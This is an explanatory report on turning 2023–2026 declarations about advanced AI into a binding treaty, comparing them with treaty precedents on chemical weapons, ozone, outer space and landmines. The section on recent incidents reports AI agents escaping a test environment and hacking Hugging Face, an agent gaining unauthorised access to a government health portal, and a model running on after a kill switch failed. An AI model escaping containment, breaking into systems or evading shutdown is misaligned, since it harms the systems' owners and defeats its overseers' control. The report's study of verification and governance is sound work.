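# From Declarations of Concern to Binding International Agreements on Dual-Use AI

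## What separates a declaration from a binding treaty

Since 2023, governments have signed several joint statements about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. These political declarations record shared views or intentions, and a government that ignores one breaks no law. A treaty is a written agreement between states, or between states and international organisations, that binds its parties under international law. As of early December 2026, no treaty in force both sets specific limits on the most capable AI models and backs them with dedicated funding and verification (collecting and judging evidence about whether parties keep their obligations).

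Governments have moved from declarations to treaties in other fields, including chemical weapons, and an AI treaty would have to go through the same legal process. Besides agreeing on a text, governments would need to set up the bodies, procedures, rules and funding that make the treaty work. In international relations, the term "regime" refers to a treaty together with these supporting parts.

### How a state becomes bound

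The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, in force since 1980, sets out the rules for making treaties. By February 2026, 118 states had ratified it, according to the encyclopaedia article *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, but the United States had not. The convention largely wrote down customary law, the rules that states already treated as binding, which limits the effect of not ratifying it, according to *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* in LegaCarta's treaty database.

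Article 2 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980) defines a treaty as any written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". A document called a "declaration" could therefore be a treaty if the governments behind it intended it to be one, and an "accord" may not be binding.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and requires their destruction, went through the usual stages in order. The dates come from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2018), which administers the treaty.

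Diplomats authorized by their governments first negotiate a text and then adopt it, which fixes the wording. Under the Vienna rules, adoption requires the consent of every state that helped draft the text, except at an international conference, where two-thirds of those voting are enough unless they choose another rule. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva adopted the chemical weapons text on 3 September 1992, but the text did not yet bind any state.

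The Chemical Weapons Convention then opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993. A signature can bind a state by itself if the treaty gives it that effect, but large multilateral treaties usually also require ratification, by which a signatory consents to be bound. Signatories ratify the Convention according to their own "constitutional processes". Signature and ratification are separated so that a legislature can refuse what the diplomats agreed and officials have time to prepare any domestic law the treaty will need.

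Signing still has some legal effect. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. This duty is narrow. A state that had signed but not ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention would arguably breach it by shipping nerve gas abroad to put it permanently out of inspectors' reach, but probably not by leaving its stock in a bunker, since the duty to destroy the stock would not yet apply. Israel signed that convention in January 1993 but has never ratified it, according to the Arms Control Association, which lists 193 parties.

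A state ratifies the Chemical Weapons Convention by depositing a formal document with the UN Secretary-General. A state that did not sign in time can accede instead, which has the same effect in a single step, as Syria did in September 2013.

Even a state that has ratified a treaty is not bound by its obligations until the treaty enters into force. If the text has no rule for when this happens, the Vienna Convention requires every negotiating state to consent first, which gives each of them a veto. Drafters therefore nearly always include a rule. The chemical weapons negotiators chose 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no sooner than two years after the treaty opened for signature. Hungary deposited the 65th ratification on 31 October 1996, and the convention entered into force on 29 April 1997, more than four years after it opened for signature in Paris. The United States and China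 had both ratified four days earlier. Russia did not ratify until that November, so it was not a party for the first seven months.

Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith and cannot use domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. The treaty creates no duties for a state that stays out, unless that state consents or the rule has separately become customary law. This is a serious limit for AI because very few countries host the companies that build the most capable models. If one of those countries declined to ratify a treaty, its companies would have only the duties their own government imposed.

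A binding treaty can also allow its parties to leave. Article XVI of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* lets a party withdraw on 90 days' notice if the party itself decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

Whether an agreement is binding is therefore too crude a test of how much a government has given up. Political scientists and lawyers often use a finer test from *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), which scores an agreement on three scales.

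Obligation is the degree to which a rule is legally binding. If a state breaks a binding rule, the states it injures can make a legal claim and seek reparation. If the rule is non-binding, they can protest and apply political pressure but have no legal claim.

Precision is how clearly a rule defines what a state must, may or must not do. Vague rules are common in domestic law ("do not drive recklessly") and cause little trouble there, because courts work out the meaning case by case. International courts are fewer and weaker, so states mostly interpret for themselves the vague rules that are supposed to restrain them.

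Delegation is the extent to which states authorize a third party, such as a court, inspectorate or expert body, to apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps write further rules.

An agreement can rank high on one scale and low on another. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, yet it delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East-West agreement on security and human rights, was moderately precise, but its signatories deliberately made it non-binding. European competition law began with broad wording and a strong court, which gradually turned the wording into detailed law. Abbott and colleagues regard loose rules with strong delegation as a common and effective answer to uncertainty. This is relevant to AI, where a technical limit that looks sensible at the start of a negotiation may be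 obsolete by the end.

The Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, is far from a binding treaty. On the risks of the most advanced AI, the participants resolve to cooperate "to identify, understand and as appropriate act, through existing international fora" (UK Government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Article IV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, on destroying existing weapons, is a useful comparison.

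| | Bletchley sentence | Chemical Weapons Convention, Article IV |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Governments "resolve" to cooperate | Each party "shall destroy" its chemical weapons |
| Precision | Action "as appropriate", with no date or quantity | Destruction starts within two years of the treaty binding the party and ends within ten years of the treaty's entry into force |
| Delegation | Existing forums and future summits, none with new powers | Inspectors verify on site, and an Executive Council sets the schedule for states that join after the ten years |

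The Bletchley Declaration does not expressly deny that it has legal force, but it lacks the usual features of a treaty. It refers to "countries represented" rather than parties, and it has no clause on ratification or entry into force. The words "as appropriate" do the most to make its commitments imprecise. A government that did nothing could claim that no action had been appropriate, and no one could show that it had broken its word.

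Article IV is not entirely hard law either. The convention's annex has a procedure for extending the ten-year deadline. States also delegated a good deal of the fact-finding but much less of the judging, and a dispute between parties goes to the International Court of Justice only if both agree.

High scores also do not guarantee a good treaty. Abbott and colleagues deliberately exclude from their definition how strict a rule is and whether states obey it. A binding, precise and closely inspected duty to publish an annual summary of AI policy would score well on all three scales without restraining anyone. They also do not claim that harder law is always better, since softer arrangements sometimes suit governments whose interests diverge. They concede that the effect of legal form on behaviour is difficult to isolate, because states comply for many other reasons, including reputation and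 reciprocity. Their best evidence that form matters is that governments take great care over it. This is suggestive but indirect, since governments could be wrong about what that care achieves.

### The terms an AI treaty would have to define

To bring the Bletchley sentence up to the standard of Article IV, negotiators might write something like this invented clause: "Each party shall notify the treaty organisation, 60 days in advance, of any training run on its territory that will use more than 10^26 FLOP, and shall admit the organisation's inspectors." The treaty organisation is the standing body that administers a treaty, and 10^26 FLOP is a threshold, a measured level at which a duty begins to apply. A clause like this depends on definitions, and three terms come up constantly.

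**Dual-use technology** serves both peaceful purposes and military or otherwise harmful ones. Many chemicals are dual-use. Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, for example, are on the convention's schedule for chemicals that industry may produce in large commercial quantities. The drafters could not ban such substances outright, so they defined a chemical weapon partly by intent. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, agriculture, medicine or research, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. AI is also dual-use. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model that newer ones have since overtaken, beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That skill is useful both to a vaccine laboratory and to someone trying to grow a pathogen for an attack.

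A **frontier model** is one of the most capable AI models that exist at a given time. The Bletchley Declaration uses a similar idea, general-purpose models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models", and adds narrower systems that could cause harm. This wording works in a declaration but would cause trouble in a treaty because "today" is ambiguous. If it means November 2023, the definition now covers many ordinary models. If it means the current date, a company cannot be sure whether its model is covered until it knows what its competitors have built.

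**Training compute** is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, a floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in 2025. A chip performing 10^15 operations per second would need more than 3,000 years to do that much arithmetic, and 10,000 such chips would need about 116 days.

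Compute appeals to treaty drafters because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas the Bletchley governments acknowledged that the capabilities of frontier models are hard to predict. But compute measures the resources used to train a model, not the capabilities that governments fear.

### The risks governments name

Two of the four fears that recur in official statements concern weapons and cyberattacks. The first is that a model will help someone make a biological or chemical weapon they could not have made alone. The second is that a model will find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. Both are forms of malicious use, one of three broad categories of risk in the International AI Safety Report 2026, which drew on more than 100 experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, according to CADE's *Second International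 AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*.

Unlike misuse, loss of human control can happen without anyone intending harm. The Bletchley Declaration refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system pursues something its makers did not want and they cannot correct or stop it. Punishing misuse would not address this risk, so a treaty would have to cover a model's developers as well as the people who misuse it.

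The remaining fear is military use, such as weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. The Bletchley Declaration does not mention it, and governments have mostly addressed it in separate declarations. Limits on military use are also awkward to negotiate because states would be restricting their own armed forces.

### From statement to working regime

Governments that want to turn shared concern into a working regime need to take roughly the following steps. Negotiators usually work on steps 3 to 7 together, because a state's view of the limits depends on who will check them and who will pay.

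1. State the shared concern in a political declaration.
2. Choose a forum and agree on a mandate to negotiate.
3. Settle the legal form. This may be a single treaty, or a framework convention, which sets goals and institutions first and leaves specific limits to later treaties attached to it, called protocols. The rules for entry into force and amendment belong here too.
4. Write the controls: what parties must ban, limit or report, and above what threshold.
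5. Agree on how to verify that parties comply.
6. Design the treaty organisation and decide how to fund it.
7. Give states reasons to join, and agree on how to respond to violations.
8. Adopt, sign and ratify the treaty, so that it enters into force and the organisation can begin its work.

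## What governments have declared about advanced AI since 2023

Governments have taken the first of those steps, stating the shared concern, at least seven times since November 2023. None of the seven texts creates a legal duty, but they show what governments have already been willing to sign, and treaty negotiators would start from there. Where a list of signatories has grown, the table gives the date of each count.

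| Text | Signatories | Notable absences | Most specific promise | Deadline, money or follow-up body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Russia | Identify shared risks and build national policies to match | Further summits |
| Seoul Declaration and Ministerial Statement, 21–22 May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 nations | China | Develop shared thresholds for severe risks | Proposals before the Paris summit |
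| Paris AI Action Summit statement, 11 February 2025 | 58 countries | United States, United Kingdom | Continue work on AI transparency | Further summits and forums |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Dozens of countries, including the United States and China | Neither leading AI power | Voluntary initiatives | No binding deadline |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch; 32 and the Commission by 20 November | United States, China; at launch also the United Kingdom and France | Explore an international institution that can set standards and enable verification | Expert talks, with no timetable |
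| Paris Call for AI Security, 9 November 2026 | 17 states and 10 developers by 20 November; 18 leaders and 11 AI leaders by 23 November | No Chinese official on the published list of participants | Put non-sensitive test results in a shared public repository | No timetable; builds on an existing network of testing institutes |
| Bridgetown Call to Action, 23 November 2026 | Issued by the summit, with no negotiated text | Does not apply | Begin talks on a shared framework for managing AI risks | Framework within a year; appeals for investment |

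### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The main achievement at Bletchley was the range of governments that agreed, which included both the United States and China, as James and Suleiman reported in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (2023). The next day, a smaller group that did not include China took up something more concrete. *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), the chair's summary of a leaders' session, lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies as supporters of joint work on testing new models.

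The same ten countries and the EU endorsed *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) and its annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). The annex led to a network of national testing institutes, which still exists under a new name, so at least one of these declarations produced a working body.

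The agreement ministers reached at Seoul came closer to a treaty threshold than any other government text has. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as AI helping people build biological and chemical weapons. They were to discuss proposals before the next summit, in France.

The statement from the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 contained no thresholds. Its signatories only "note the voluntary commitments" from the earlier summits and promise to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to the integrity of information. France had deliberately changed the focus. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism and opportunity. The French hosted more than 1,000 participants from over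 100 countries, while the British had capped their summit at 100 people from 30 countries. CSIS judged that the larger gathering made consensus much harder.

China was among the 58 countries that signed the Paris summit's statement, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), while the United States and the United Kingdom refused. A British spokesperson, quoted in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, complained that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided the harder questions about national security. The United States gave no official reason at the time, but Vice President JD Vance warned against heavy regulation in a speech at the summit. A stronger text might have won over Britain, but it would hardly have persuaded the United States.

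India hosted the next meeting in New Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit, whereas the Bletchley meeting had been called the AI Safety Summit. The United States and China both endorsed the closing declaration, but its initiatives were voluntary. Over these four summits, governments mostly gained wider support by making their commitments less precise. Ten countries had backed joint testing, but getting 58 to agree required a much vaguer text.

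### The break-in at Hugging Face

A series of incidents made safety a top priority again. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software themselves) had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

A developer's AI agents worked with a large group of other agents in an attack that lasted for days, and nobody noticed until Hugging Face raised the alarm, according to *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, an opinion article in Common Dreams. The developer learned what its agents had done from Hugging Face, the victim. Because the agents were still being tested, a rule that applied only when a company released a model would have come too late.

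Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's summary of September's events, lists further containment failures at Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. On 23 September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a government health statistics portal in June. Australia was one of the Bletchley governments that had described such "unintended issues of control" as a possibility in 2023.

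### The three demands of the September call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September, during the UN General Assembly. The text is less than a page long. Its preamble refers to AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* links this passage to the Hugging Face attack and similar cases.

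Counts of the signatories vary by date and source. Twenty-two people signed at launch, but two were Finnish and one signed for the European Commission, which leaves 20 countries. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. By 20 November the total was 32 states and the Commission, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The early list did not include the United States, China, Britain or France (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026), so the launch signatories governed none of the companies with the most capable models.

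The signatories say companies should develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators sufficient access. The word "mandatory" is odd in a demand addressed to companies, because only a government can make testing mandatory. A treaty would have to place that duty on governments, for instance by requiring each party to forbid the release of a frontier model on its territory until an approved evaluator had tested it. The drafters would also have to settle who counts as qualified and how much access is sufficient, including whether evaluators see only the finished product or also the model without its safeguards and the developer's internal records.

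The term "pre-deployment" causes a second problem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, so more testing before release would not by itself have prevented the attack, and careless testing can cause one. An obligation to test models would also have to require containing them during the test.

Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. This is the only demand that the signatories could begin to meet by themselves. Some of them have agencies that could exchange reports immediately, but getting the reports is difficult because most of the information belongs to companies in countries that did not sign. A duty to report also does not help when the developer fails to notice an incident, as happened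 in the Hugging Face case.

The signatories say UN member states should explore setting up an international body that could write standards, "enable verification", and convene states once a model passes certain capability thresholds. On the scales that Abbott and colleagues use, the obligation is close to zero, since a government can explore an institution for years without creating one. But the body's proposed functions are more specific than anything in the summit declarations. Enabling verification could mean running inspections or just publishing methods for others to use. The signatories don't say what states might decide once convened, and they give the body no power to order a halt.

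The choice of capability thresholds instead of compute thresholds also matters, because if the states met only after a test had found a dangerous capability, the model would already exist.

Støre compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison is more ambitious than the call itself, as was some of the press coverage. For example, cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* describes an institution that would set binding standards and carry out checks, although the word "binding" does not appear in the call.

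In the same article, Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected to seeking a global agreement, arguing that it would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He thinks governments have lost control of the companies more than of the technology, and that the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing existing European law and laws against hacking, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions. He is right that such laws could work faster than a treaty, but his argument assumes that the leading companies' home governments are willing to use them. A law in one country also does not bind a developer in another. Governments could enforce existing laws while they negotiate a treaty.

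Leaders from 31 countries met online on 28 October to discuss what to do next, according to Calea Europeană's *Inteligența Artificială a devenit o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* (2026). The meeting produced a joint statement by Støre and Stubb and a promise of expert-level talks, but EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) found no timetable for them. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made the most practical suggestion, a pilot scheme for sharing incident reports, including near misses, as aviation authorities do. He said this would "build confidence before moving towards a wider framework", according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. Romania's foreign minister raised disinformation and military uses, neither of which the call mentions.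 The range of subjects will probably grow as more members join, as it did at the summits.

### The Paris Call and Bridgetown

On 9 November Macron hosted a meeting on AI safety, a topic he had steered the 2025 summit away from. The leaders of Britain, Canada, Japan, Norway and several other countries took part, as did the US Treasury Secretary and executives from seven AI companies, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). At the end, companies and governments jointly signed the Paris Call for AI Security.

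The Paris Call is more detailed than the September call. Its signatories agree to build a common framework for evaluating models, covering malicious uses and loss of control. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results in standard formats in one public repository. Developers promise to disclose their systems' capabilities and known risks, to let qualified independent experts evaluate the systems, and to set up ways to interrupt them. Policymakers promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders. Governments also plan secure channels for whistleblowers.

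The repository is the easiest promise to check, because anyone could see whether it exists and what each company has put in it. But the companies limited it to "non-sensitive" results, which excludes those that matter most to other governments, such as a model's skill at designing pathogens or attacking networks. A company could honour the Paris wording on interruption by installing a switch that does not work. Fladgate reports that on 20 September an automated kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. An obligation would therefore need to require regular tests of the switch.

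The French presidency's communiqué sets no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, which suggests that even supporters would resist a single inspection system. In a later video message, on 23 November, Macron proposed giving the text some force by making agreement to its principles a condition for access to markets.

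Macron was addressing a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, co-hosted by the UN and the Barbadian government. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states there to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", with common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted states to develop it within a year. That is the clearest deadline in any of the 2026 texts, but Guterres cannot oblige states to meet it and leaves office at the end of December.

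The UN also tried to limit expectations for the framework. Global Issues quotes Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, as saying, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries would use it to build their own safety institutions. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome and left military uses off the agenda. The Bridgetown Call to Action concentrates on investment in poorer countries, and participants proposed regional pools of AI chips. This emphasis reflects a gap in capacity. According to Gill, high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, compared with six in low-income countries.

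Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made the bluntest demands. When asked, she agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency. She wanted the cut-off written into the terms of sale. If the seller agrees, a small state can get this in a contract without waiting for a treaty.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

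China and the United States did not sign the September call, but Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington the same week. They agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying the two countries will "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

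The channel could help if AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company and Beijing needed to know whether the attack was deliberate. The researcher Christopher LaRoche has argued that neither government currently has a clear way to reassure the other. But the two sides have not defined what counts as an incident. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether it would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. The staffing question is at least as important as the definition, since a diplomat who had to call the laboratory for answers would be of little help in the first hour.

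The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, but he described the agreement in two ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him referring first to human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later to "no major military operation" being launched without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the order to begin a campaign, after which drones could choose targets without human involvement. Neither side has defined "major" or "involved", and a human who approves a list of a thousand targets in a minute is arguably involved. Negotiators in talks on autonomous weapons have struggled with similar wording for years.

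These commitments are thin, and before the Shenzhen meeting Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". But they involve the two governments that matter most, neither of which signed the September call. Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which would overlap with what the Norwegian and Finnish group is asking for.

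### What companies have promised

Companies have made pledges too. Sixteen signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK government, 2024) in May 2024, and others had joined by February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, summarises them as three expected outcomes, which concern managing risks, accountability for managing them, and openness about how this is done. Most importantly, each company promised to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has crossed them.

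The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is mostly about who checks. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The six were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* explains, a company should have four layers of control:

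1. internal controls that monitor a model during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The first layer covers training as well as release, so it addresses the Hugging Face attack better than the September call's pre-deployment testing does. But the accord contains no promise to stop like the one made in Seoul. It also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could pass audits that have little in common. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended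 the meeting but did not sign.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "police yourselves". According to Infosecurity Magazine, the signatories did accept that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

There is little measured evidence on whether companies keep such promises. At Bletchley, four major developers agreed to open their systems for testing before release. Nearly six months later, three of the four had not given the British testing institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). That is a poor record, although it covers only one promise at an early date. Compliance could be measured only because the promise was specific and a public body was waiting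 for the access.

The newest company text, the Dumfries House Principles for AI, is also the least demanding. King Charles III launched it on 4 December with executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and others present. Under the principles, developers and deployers share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), but the principles are not meant to shape future regulation.

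### Common ground and omissions

The September call, the Paris Call, Guterres's proposed framework and the White House Accord all support independent evaluation of advanced models. The accord's signatories include the leading American developers, so a treaty duty to admit outside evaluators would make legally binding something they have already accepted in principle. Incident reporting has nearly as much support, and the US-China channel is a narrow form of it. Evaluation and incident reporting look like the easiest duties to draft first. Human control has even more support, but mostly as a slogan that almost everyone can endorse because nobody has specified which decisions a human must make.

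The omissions are more serious. No government text specifies an amount of training compute or a test score at which a duty begins, although ministers promised at Seoul to work on thresholds. None sets a penalty for breaking a promise or commits a government to a share of the costs. Only the US-China understanding mentions military uses. The Paris Call at least raises liability for cross-border harm, but it leaves the rules to its signatories.

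Governments have also asked for less than some leaders of the companies they would regulate. In September, the heads of OpenAI and xAI, along with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, publicly endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow frontier development, according to Fladgate. The governments' call that month did not include a slowdown. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a civil-society appeal, had urged governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026. By early December, none of the seven declarations contained an enforceable prohibition.

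## How earlier declarations of concern became binding treaties

Governments have sometimes moved quickly from shared concern to binding limits. The time from the first joint text to the signing of a treaty with limits was 14 months for landmines, two and a half years for ozone, just over three years for outer space and 22 years for atomic energy. Governments have also adopted a pandemic treaty, but no state can sign it yet.

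### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, were rising into the stratosphere and destroying the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) adopted a research plan in 1977 and decided in 1981 to have a convention drafted, according to IISD's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2025). Diplomats finished the text of the Vienna Convention on 22 March 1985, a British minister told Parliament that week (Hansard, 1985). The convention is binding, but it covers research, monitoring and cooperation and does not limit any chemical.

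Governments were already working on limits to CFCs when British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference. UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (January 1985) mentions a possible draft protocol to control the chemicals. The Vienna conference also passed a resolution, reproduced on the Dutch legal database Overheid.nl, that authorised a conference to adopt such a protocol "if possible in 1987", without waiting for the convention to enter into force. European industry opposed the resolution. Central College's *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), a student essay based on the chief American negotiator's book, credits Denmark, West Germany, the Netherlands and UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, with getting it passed. The discovery of the hole, which popular accounts say shocked governments into action, therefore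 added urgency to a process that already had a draft and a target date.

Formal talks began in December 1986 and took nine months, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). The main dispute was whether to cap production, as the Europeans wanted, or consumption (production plus imports minus exports), as the Americans wanted. Europe exported about 40% of what it made, so under a production cap its companies could have supplied their home market by cutting exports, leaving foreign customers short. In an oral history published by ADST, an archive of diplomats' recollections, the American negotiator Robert Reinstein said that he and a European counterpart agreed over dinner to cap both. Neither had instructions that allowed him to propose this, so they got a Swedish delegate to do it.

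Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989. Industrialised countries had to freeze their use of five CFCs and then halve it by 2000. Developing countries got ten extra years, and many would not have joined without them.

Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that substitutes for CFCs made the Montreal Protocol possible. DuPont, which made a quarter of the world's CFCs, patented a process for the leading alternative in 1980 and applied for more than 20 further patents around the time of the protocol. Public pressure was modest. In an American poll taken just after the signing, ozone ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems.

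However, Reinstein recalled that the substitutes cost more and worked slightly less well, which is one reason the negotiators restricted trade with countries that stayed out. DuPont stood to gain because a law would remove the cheaper product from the market, while its British rival ICI had no substitute ready. A substitute was not enough by itself to bring about an agreement, since DuPont had identified its main one in 1976, 11 years before governments agreed on any limits.

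### Outer space

The United States and the Soviet Union had both exploded nuclear weapons in space by the end of 1962, and one American test had damaged several satellites. In October 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution calling on states not to put nuclear weapons into orbit. On 13 December it unanimously adopted a declaration of legal principles for space, which was also non-binding. One of the principles was that no country may claim the Moon.

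President Lyndon Johnson proposed a treaty in May 1966, when the United States and the Soviet Union were racing to land on the Moon and each had reason to fear that the other would claim it. The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967 and entered into force that October. It repeats many principles from the UN's 1963 declaration on outer space almost word for word and adds a binding ban on placing weapons of mass destruction in orbit.

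The two superpowers gave up very little by agreeing to the treaty. A missile launched from the ground could hit a city faster and more accurately than a bomb in orbit, and the treaty did not restrict ground-launched missiles or spy satellites. They agreed because each cared more about keeping the other's bombs out of orbit than about putting its own there.

### Landmines

Talks on landmines under an existing treaty on conventional weapons ended on 3 May 1996 without a ban. Human Rights Watch (2011) describes the campaign that followed as growing out of the failure of those talks. That October, Canada hosted 50 states that favoured a ban. On the last day, its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting all governments back to Ottawa before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty banning landmines.

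Austria supplied a draft of a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Between February and June 1997, governments discussed it in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels, and the number in favour of a binding ban grew from about 50 to more than 100, according to a brochure from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2017). The United States joined the final negotiation in Oslo late and asked for an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay. It withdrew when the others refused. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group that followed the talks, reported that the withdrawal did not change the substance of the text. Canada held its signing ceremony on 3 December 1997, and 122 countries signed, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty*.

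Mines had been maiming civilians for decades, and six campaign groups had been demanding a ban since 1992, so no single discovery or crisis explains the timing. The ban resulted from the campaigners' evidence and the efforts of a few determined middle-sized states, helped by growing doubts about how useful mines were to armies. Moving quickly meant going ahead without the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, which all stayed out. The ban has also proved easier to keep in peacetime. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026.

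### Atomic energy and the Baruch Plan

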